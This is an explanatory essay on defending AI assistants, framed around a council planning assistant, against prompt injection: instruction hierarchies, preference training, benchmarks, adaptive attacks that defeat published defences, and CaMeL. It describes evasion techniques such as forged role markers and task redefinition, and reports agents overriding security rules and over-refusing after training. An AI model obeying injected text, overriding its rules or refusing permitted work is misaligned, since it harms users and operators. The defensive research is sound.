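*The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), argued that prompt injection, jailbreaks and system prompt extraction all happened because models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. The paper compared this to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposed similar levels for text. The system message had the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and tool results.

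A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the purpose of the higher-ranked ones. For example, if an operator sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. The researchers called the first instruction aligned and the second misaligned. An operating system can check a program's privileges exactly, but a language model has to judge whether two pieces of ordinary prose are compatible, and it can get this wrong.

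### How OpenAI ranks instructions now

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has six levels. "Developer" is its word for the operator.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The *Model Spec* only | Never help to create biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI, through the *Model Spec* or a system message | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The operator's messages | Don't give legal advice |
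| User | The user's messages | Answer in Polish |
| Guideline | Defaults in the *Model Spec* that context can displace | Don't swear, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, images and the model's own messages | A sentence in an objector's letter |

When instructions conflict, the model should first collect every instruction that has some authority. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one, drop any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follow the rest. If two root rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing.

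Suppose a resident asks the planning assistant, in one message, to answer in Polish, check her extension against the size limits and tell her whether she would win an appeal. The council's prompt forbids legal advice. The assistant retrieves a neighbour's objection, which contains an instruction for any AI system to record the application as withdrawn. The assistant should answer in Polish and check the measurements, because no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with either request. It should tell her that it won't predict the outcome of an appeal. It can report the neighbour's objections, but it should not record the application as withdrawn. It should also disregard any instruction in the council's prompt that a root rule forbids.

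A higher-ranked source can give authority to a lower one. For example, the council could tell the assistant to follow the planning register on whether a case is still open. The assistant would then treat the register's entry as decisive, but not an entry supposedly quoted in a letter.

The edition of 29 October 2026 keeps this ranking and places it under the first of its five values, faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so that a user can explicitly override it. OpenAI also added a root rule requiring the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. This should make it harder for an attacker to excuse damage by calling it an exercise. But because explicit instructions can override the rule, the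 model still has to identify who is giving them.

OpenAI usually writes the *Model Spec* up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the new edition still warns that the models fall short of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind the text and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

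### Building the training examples

Wallace and colleagues needed training examples of both obeying and ignoring lower-ranked text. For aligned instructions, they took a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request.

For misaligned instructions, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In the council's case, the training answer to a question about a design statement would be the same with or without the hidden command. To find commands that worked, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when its injections confused the first model.

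The harmless examples are essential because without them, a model could learn to resist injections by ignoring everything users ask, which would make it useless. The researchers did use this simpler approach for web pages and tool results, where they treated every instruction as misaligned.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, worked much less well. The trained model became too cautious on two tests, one of harmless questions about its system message and one of permitted requests written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

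Much of the later work trains models on pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same input, and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In pairs that teach the instruction hierarchy, the preferred answer follows the higher-ranked source.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, used a solver, a program that finds the best solution under fixed constraints, to decide which instructions the preferred answer should follow. Their software splits the input into single instructions and uses another language model to find contradictions. Each instruction i then receives a weight:

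wᵢ = B^(K − Aᵢ)

A is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for everything else, K is the number of levels, and B is a large number. The solver picks the set of instructions with the greatest total weight that contains no contradictions. If B is 10 and K is 3, the council's rule against legal advice weighs 1,000 and each of the resident's requests weighs 100. The solver therefore keeps the rule and drops her question about the appeal, but it also keeps her request for Polish, which contradicts nothing. B has to be large enough for the number of instructions, because with these weights eleven user requests that all contradicted the council's rule would outweigh it.

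The researchers used this method to build 43,380 training examples, 30,594 with a conflict and 12,786 without. Most of the conflicts were everyday ones, such as a system prompt that requires one output format and a user who wants another.

DPO can also penalize some mistakes more than others. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy in which the required margin between the preferred and rejected answers is larger when the conflicting levels are further apart. The training therefore penalizes a model more for following a web page over the provider than for following a user over the operator.

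### Conflicts between whole goals

A training set may still leave out a type of conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguished a task's goal from its constraints. In a request to summarise a paper in three bullet points, the summary is the goal and the three-bullet format is a constraint. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA included conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

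They filled the gap with 9,544 artificial examples. In one, the system message is an instruction to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. A short program can carry out either instruction, so the researchers could compute the preferred and rejected answers exactly, without a person or another model to judge them. They suggest that the model learns to treat the higher-ranked instruction as an operation and the lower-ranked text as the material it operates on, which is how the council's assistant should treat an applicant's letter.

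To measure the effect, they used a ratio called conflict resistance:

conflict resistance = accuracy under conflict ÷ accuracy on the reference task

The reference task is the same task without the conflict. If the planning assistant answers 90% of questions correctly on ordinary documents and 63% when the documents contain contrary instructions, its conflict resistance is 0.63 ÷ 0.90 = 0.70, meaning it has kept 70% of its ordinary performance. The ratio doesn't show how good that performance was. An assistant that fell from 50% to 45% would score 0.90, although it would give fewer correct answers in both conditions.

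The researchers trained two open-weight models with DPO and tested them on four existing benchmarks, whose conflicts differed from the artificial ones. The last two columns show the change in average conflict resistance, in percentage points.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Compared with | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts only | 9,544 | The original model | +34.3 | +19.4 |
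| Goal conflicts and part of NVIDIA's set | 15,850 | The model trained on that part of NVIDIA's set alone | +18.0 | +10.5 |

The gains were large for such odd examples, and they carried over to realistic tasks. In one test, a user asked for an analysis of a software project whose description included an instruction to run an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run the command. After training on goal conflicts, the model summarised the project and asked before installing anything.

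The second comparison is harder to interpret. The combined set had about two and a half times as many pairs as the NVIDIA examples alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the new type of conflict.

Average performance on tasks without conflicts hardly changed. Across eight benchmarks, training on goal conflicts alone raised Qwen's average by 1.7 points and lowered Gemma's by 1.1. In a few cases, conflict resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and conclude that training also needs examples without conflicts, which theirs lacked. They didn't test adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold against them.

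### Users against operators, documents against users

An operator needs to know which conflicts between instructions a model handles well. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests two kinds separately. In one, a user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In the other, a user asks for something harmless, but a tool returns text with instructions that interfere with the task. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems.

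They wrote 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one, and ran each five times on 32 model configurations. A model passed if it kept to the higher-ranked requirement. The table gives pass rates for some of the models.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% |
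| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show why one overall score isn't enough. A council that tested only whether residents could talk the assistant out of its rules would find Grok 4.20 nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.6, but would miss that Grok was much worse at ignoring instructions in applicants' documents. Open-weight models, which a council could run on its own servers, also did worse on average than closed models, especially with tool text, where they passed 55.5% of the time against 79.3%.

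Results also varied with what the injected text asked for. On average, models resisted instructions to close other people's support tickets 94% of the time, but instructions to misreport the information in a document only 45.4% of the time. They also often followed instructions to change the language or format of the answer. If this pattern holds for planning, an objector's hidden sentence is more likely to distort the assistant's summary of an application than to make it take an unauthorised action, and removing the assistant's tools would not prevent the distortion.

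The benchmark doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed. Most of its injected instructions are harmless in themselves, because the researchers wanted to test whether a model follows the hierarchy separately from whether it refuses dangerous requests. Each task has only one user message, and the researchers built the injections from templates instead of adapting them to each model.

Wording in the system prompt can improve the results, but the gain varies widely between models. A detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised the average pass rate on tool text from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. The council should include such a warning and test it on the model it uses.

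### Uneven gains and lost usefulness

Training can produce equally uneven results. Yang and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on identifying a text's language. Qwen3-4B scored 95.8 on the plain task but only 4.5 when another instruction conflicted with it. After DPO training on the solver's examples, it scored 70.7 under conflict and did no worse on the plain task. Its conflict resistance, as Chen and colleagues define it, rose from about 0.05 to 0.74. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score under conflict only from 0.6 to 15.2.

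The same training didn't make Qwen safer against deliberate attacks. Its score for resisting prompt hijacking fell from 13.1 to 9.8. Training a model to resolve good-faith conflicts between user and operator instructions doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise an attack.

Some of the training damaged the models. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama to copy the preferred answers directly, without comparing them to rejected ones, its score for following rules in a single exchange fell from 79.6 to 27.0, even when no instructions conflicted. Its score on one messaging tool fell from 92 to 0. DPO did less damage, but it cut Llama's score for identifying languages from 95.4 to 47.9 when all the instructions agreed. A council that tested only attacks could easily miss this damage, because an assistant that ignores residents' reasonable requests also ignores many malicious ones.

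Models can resist instructions in tool text and still help the user. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 answers in which models had ignored such instructions. An AI judge rated 79% of the answers as fully completing the user's task and another 17% as substantially completing it, so most were not simply refusals.

### Text that looks privileged

An instruction hierarchy depends on the model correctly identifying the source of each text. Ye and colleagues found that models do this largely by style, so an attacker can try to write like a higher-ranked source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge the formatting of a privileged role inside a tool's output. It argues that training makes correct labels a security requirement, because the model learns to give more influence to any text under a privileged label. Training data that was not designed to teach a hierarchy has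 a similar effect, because its conversations usually show models obeying the system prompt.

In IH-Benchmark, McCauley and colleagues added formatting that made an injected instruction appear to stand outside the tool's result. The average pass rate fell from 75.4% to 69.6%, and to 64.0% when the injected text also acknowledged the genuine content and asked the model to pause its original task. The effect also varied by model, and Grok 4.20 did better against the most elaborate version than against the plain one.

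Software can remove forged role markers from an applicant's letter before the model reads it, but not an official tone. Training the model to rank instructions by source more reliably also makes mislabelling by the council's own software more harmful. For example, if the software copies a supplier's tool description into the developer message, the model is more likely to follow any instructions in that description.

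Text may not need a disguise for a model to give it too much authority. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages. Under the *Model Spec*, those messages should have had no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction had granted it.

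### The cost of obeying the operator

The more faithfully a model follows its system prompt, the more useful that prompt is to anyone who controls it. This helps the council when a resident asks for legal advice or a consultant hides a command, but it also helps a criminal who writes a prompt for a phishing service or a contractor who deletes the council's rule on contested cases.

Grok 4.20 seems to show both effects. In IH-Benchmark, it usually followed its system prompt over conflicting user instructions, but in xAI's audit it misbehaved more under hostile system prompts. xAI attributed this to better instruction-following.

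In the first hierarchy experiment, however, Wallace and colleagues tested their trained model with the jailbreaks in the system message, the highest-ranked position. Resistance to jailbreaks should have fallen if the model had learned only to obey that position, but it rose by more than 30%. The model may have learned to recognise text that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests written in the same style. That skill wouldn't help against the dating-app studio, whose prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion product.

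Providers address part of the problem by ranking fixed rules above the operator's instructions. OpenAI calls these root rules, and they come only from the *Model Spec*, so a hostile operator can't gain root authority by writing a more convincing prompt. The operator can still try to get the model to break the rules, because the model learns them through training and may fail to apply them.

OpenAI also has few root rules. They mostly forbid serious harms, such as help with weapons or child abuse, and let operators decide almost everything else. No root rule covers when a planning assistant should refer a case to an officer, so the root rules would not stop the model from following the contractor's edit. A provider could add more fixed rules, but each one would also restrict honest operators, such as the drugs charity that needs frank information about doses.

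OpenAI justifies this freedom partly by arguing that operators who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That argument is weak for a council, because a resident can't take her planning application to a different one. OpenAI promises to be transparent with users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but it only encourages operators to do the same. If someone changes the council's prompt to mislead residents, the hierarchy won't protect them unless the new text breaks one of the provider's rules. Residents therefore depend on the council to control who can edit the prompt, and that control becomes more important as models get better at following the prompt.

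## The NCSC's argument that prompt injection may never be fully fixed

Training a model to rank instructions by source makes it less likely to obey a command hidden in an applicant's letter, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. In December 2025, David C of the NCSC argued that such a guarantee may never be possible. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that developers learned to prevent, and advised organisations to plan for some prompt injections to succeed.

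### Why developers could fix SQL injection

SQL is the language programs use to query most databases. Suppose the council's website lets residents search the planning register by surname. A careless developer might build each query by pasting whatever the resident types into a line of SQL. The database interprets the whole line, so if the "surname" contains the right punctuation followed by a command, it runs the command. An attacker can sometimes copy or change an entire database this way.

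A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes the query with a gap for the surname:

SELECT * FROM applications WHERE surname = ?

The database interprets the query while the gap is still empty. It then compares whatever the resident typed with the surnames in the register. It never interprets that text as SQL, so a resident who types a command gets no results.

This removes the cause of the problem, so developers don't have to recognise each new attack. But developers were slow to adopt it. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

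### The same CV in a database and in a prompt

In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. If the recruiter's software saved this CV with a parameterised query, the database would store the hidden instruction like any other text. But when the software puts the CV in a prompt, the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next.

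His argument has three premises:

1. Developers could fix SQL injection because a database can keep instructions and data apart.
2. Current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt.
3. Existing defences, such as detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking which text is data, only lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.

He concludes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

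The second premise isn't enough to establish this, because a model could learn a boundary that its design doesn't enforce, much as it learns grammar that nobody programmed into it. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and on whether a learned boundary holds when someone tries hard to break it, which has to be tested by experiment.

The comparison with databases also leaves out that a model has to interpret the data it processes, which makes the problem harder. A database can match a surname without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret a CV to score it. The CV should affect the score, so a boundary that stopped it from influencing the model at all would also prevent the model from scoring it. A sentence about ten years' experience should raise the score, while a sentence telling the model to raise it should not. Other sentences are harder to classify, such as a claim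 that the employer always interviews former staff.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its powers on their behalf. For example, the planning assistant is a confused deputy if the consultant's hidden line gets it to record an application as valid, which the consultant can't do directly.

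Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks nobody can remove the weakness, though developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful. He writes that a language model may not be a good choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. The council could probably tolerate an occasional misleading summary of objections if a planning officer also read the originals, but it could not tolerate an assistant that granted planning permission on its own.

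He gives most weight to ordinary software that limits what a misled model can do, but also recommends making injection harder. Marking external text as data can help, even with simple XML tags. He warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

In the government's implementation guide, Sotiropoulos advised against logging full prompts and responses in most cases, but David C suggests that operators may need to log the model's full input and output. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls could give early warning of an attack.

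David C makes this argument in a signed blog post, written partly in the first person and with careful hedges. He relates his advice to ETSI's technical specification, but the post is not part of that specification or of the UK Code, and an organisation can follow both without accepting his argument. Provision 3.4 of the Code contains the weaker claim that some risk will remain despite controls. News coverage tended to attribute the argument to the whole agency, as in Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Malwarebytes also notes that the NCSC had said two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", a comparison David C now considers dangerous.

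### Published defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which David C's post links to, is the best test of the third premise. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero, but the evaluations usually used a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which software repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

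The table shows results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the input and tells the model how to treat it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep separately formatted instructions and data apart | 100% of the cases tested |
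| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections in agent tasks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

David C's advice on marking data is based on Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique. In a standard test with fixed attacks, as few as 1% succeeded against Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. Both defences failed almost every time against attacks that could adapt. David C is right that marking text makes injection harder, but a council that relied on the 1% figure would badly underestimate a determined attacker.

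The filter results support his warning about bad phrases and extend it to detectors that learn from examples. Many successful injections looked like office procedure, such as a note that staff must complete an extra step before rescheduling a meeting. A detector that blocked such notes would also block many genuine ones. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

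Another defence, Data Sentinel, tells a detector model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the phrase, the software treats the text as an attack. The researchers got around this with text that redefined the task. In one test, the application asked whether a passage was positive or negative, and the attack got the model to judge whether it was spam instead, while still passing the check. The difficulty is the same as with the CV, because the attack changed what the model treated as its task.

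These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, could see the detector's confidence scores. A real attacker might lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, so they didn't measure the resources each attack would need. They note that the figures aren't comparable across defences, because the tests differed. The study is strong evidence against these 12 defences, but it can't show that every future defence will fail.

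### Tests of agents by governments and the public

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap when it tested agents running a commercial model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released on 17 January 2025, describes the tests. It uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces with tools for email, travel, messaging and banking. In each test, the agent came across a document or message containing an attack while doing an ordinary task.

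The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

CAISI also found important differences between harmful tasks that an average doesn't show. Some succeeded far more often than others, and their consequences ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both dangerous and easy.

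A later public competition covered more models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To win, an attacker usually had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action and give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

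Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and broke every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the researchers worked for companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the competition hid the models' names from the attackers.

The most capable models weren't always the safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that red-teaming tests can help organisations choose between models. The council shouldn't assume that the newest or most capable model is the safest one for reading letters from strangers.

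A malicious letter's chance of working against the council could be lower or higher than the 0.5% success rate. The attackers could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a consultant would usually know much less. But many of the attempts were failed experiments, and a consultant could test an attack in practice runs and send it only if it had worked. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

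### How repeated attempts add up

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 1% success rate, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The table applies the formula to this rate and to two rates that OpenAI measured for its 2026 models.

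| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores an injection once will probably ignore the same text again. Some targets are also much harder than others, so repeated attempts may keep succeeding on the easy ones and failing on the rest.

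CAISI tested attacks on five harmful tasks, and the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate had risen to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost exactly 100%.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that without extra safeguards, a single attack on an agent using a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level after about eight. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks worked, even after 200 attempts, so whether the model is safe enough can depend on the job.

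In the public competition, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios. If attackers had spread their attempts evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that the model had a few weak points and was much stronger elsewhere.

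The formula can also be too optimistic because attackers who find a method that works can reuse it, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, successes against several models rose sharply at certain points, possibly because attackers had found effective methods and begun reusing them. Defenders can reduce attackers' chances by noticing failed attempts and blocking the sender. The formula shows why a low success rate isn't reassuring by itself, but it wouldn't give the council a reliable forecast of how often applicants will succeed.

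### Success rates have fallen

The 2026 models resist injection much better than earlier ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025, with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, and most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Success rates were much lower in the later competition, although part of the drop may reflect its stricter definition of success, which usually required the attacker to hide the attack from the user.

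*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models with prompt injections while they learned to resist it. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. It then used the attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that insert fake reasoning into the prompt worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

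Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a success rate of 0.21% for the newer model, about one-eighteenth as high. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, the company that hosted both competitions. Across all its tests of attacks on agents, though, Anthropic found the model broadly comparable to two earlier ones.

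Suppose the council receives 20 doctored documents a year, each with an independent chance of success. Lowering that chance from 3.77% to 0.21% reduces the chance that at least one works in a year from about 54% to about 4%.

But the 0.21% figure comes from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and OpenAI trained Astra against attacks of that kind. The improvement was smaller on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected from its competitions, where the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Those attacks also predate Astra's release, so people who could study the new model might do better.

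Low success rates for human attackers can also mislead. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition and compared GPT-Red with human attackers, all targeting GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Less than a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than their automated search, with success rates of 100% and 69% on a selected set of tests. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, but others could train something similar.

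*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports that attacks still succeed against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The evidence so far fits David C's hedged conclusion, since providers have made injection much rarer but none has shown that it can't happen.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

A model could perhaps receive instructions and data through separate channels, as a database does. StruQ attempts this with software that puts the two in separate sections of the input and training that teaches the model to follow only the instruction section. Nasr and colleagues could write only in the data section, but their attacks still succeeded in every case they tested, often by imitating a system-level message.

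The format separated the text, but the same network processed both sections together. A parameterised query works because the database finishes interpreting the command before it handles the data. A language model can't finish interpreting first, because it has to interpret the data too.

David C's claim covers only current models, and a different kind might resist prompt injection better. Developers can also split the work between models, so that the one that chooses actions never receives the untrusted text. This limits what an attacker can make the system do, but the attacker can still mislead the model that reads the text, which may then give an officer a false summary.

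### People are deceived too

Planning officers can also fall for a forged drawing or a convincing phone call, and councils still trust them with applications. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI also now views injection much like social engineering, in which attackers manipulate employees.

The comparison rightly shows that a system can be usable even if it can be deceived, and David C doesn't claim otherwise. But councils trust officers partly because other controls limit the damage from a mistake. An officer usually can't approve a major development alone, and colleagues can question a strange decision.

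Attackers can also rehearse a trick a thousand times on a copy of a model, which they can't do with a person. OpenAI demonstrated this on a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An operator watching the live system for failed attempts would not have seen the practice attempts.

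A successful trick can also work on many systems at once. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But providers can train a model against a newly discovered trick and update it for every customer, which is much faster than retraining every planning officer in the country.

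An officer can earn more responsibility through years of good work. The assistant's record on ordinary applications is weaker evidence that it should be given more, because that record shows little about how the model will respond to an attack designed for it. CAISI's testers raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81% without changing the model.

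## Limiting what a misled model can do

If a council can't be sure that its assistant will ignore a command hidden in a letter, it has to limit what happens when the assistant obeys one. It needs deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. David C suggests preparing for the worst case, in which the attacker can use the assistant's tools directly. With the planning assistant, an applicant could then validate their own application.

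He points to CaMeL as one of the first major attempts to design a system this way. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. A planner receives the user's request and decides which tools to use. A reader processes emails, files and other untrusted text, but has no tools. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the planner never receives the untrusted text or the contents of the reader's results. It refers to each result by a name, such as "address".

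In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says that the interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. A value derived from untrusted text is therefore also treated as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the inputs and their tags.

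### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The planner might write this program:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
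document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes, replacing Bob's address with their own and adding an instruction to forward other files.

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request alone, so the edited notes can't affect it.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
3. The reader extracts the document's name and the attacker's address. It may try to obey the added instruction, but it can only return text.
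4. The interpreter fetches the document and records who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy. The address came from the notes and isn't one the user trusts, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

The agent never forwards the other files, because no line in the program does so. Willison's original design would also have kept those files from being forwarded, but it would have sent Bob's document to the attacker by following the correct plan with the wrong address. CaMeL adds the tags and policies to prevent this.

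Some attacks still work. The attacker could change the document's name instead of Bob's address, so that Bob receives the wrong file. A policy can prevent this only if Bob isn't allowed to read that file. An attacker whose address the user already trusts might also get the document. And if the user has never written to Bob, Bob's real address triggers the same approval request as the attacker's, and the user has to tell them apart.

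### Results on AgentDojo

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. They turned on CaMeL's policies and had nobody available to approve blocked actions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL |
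|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
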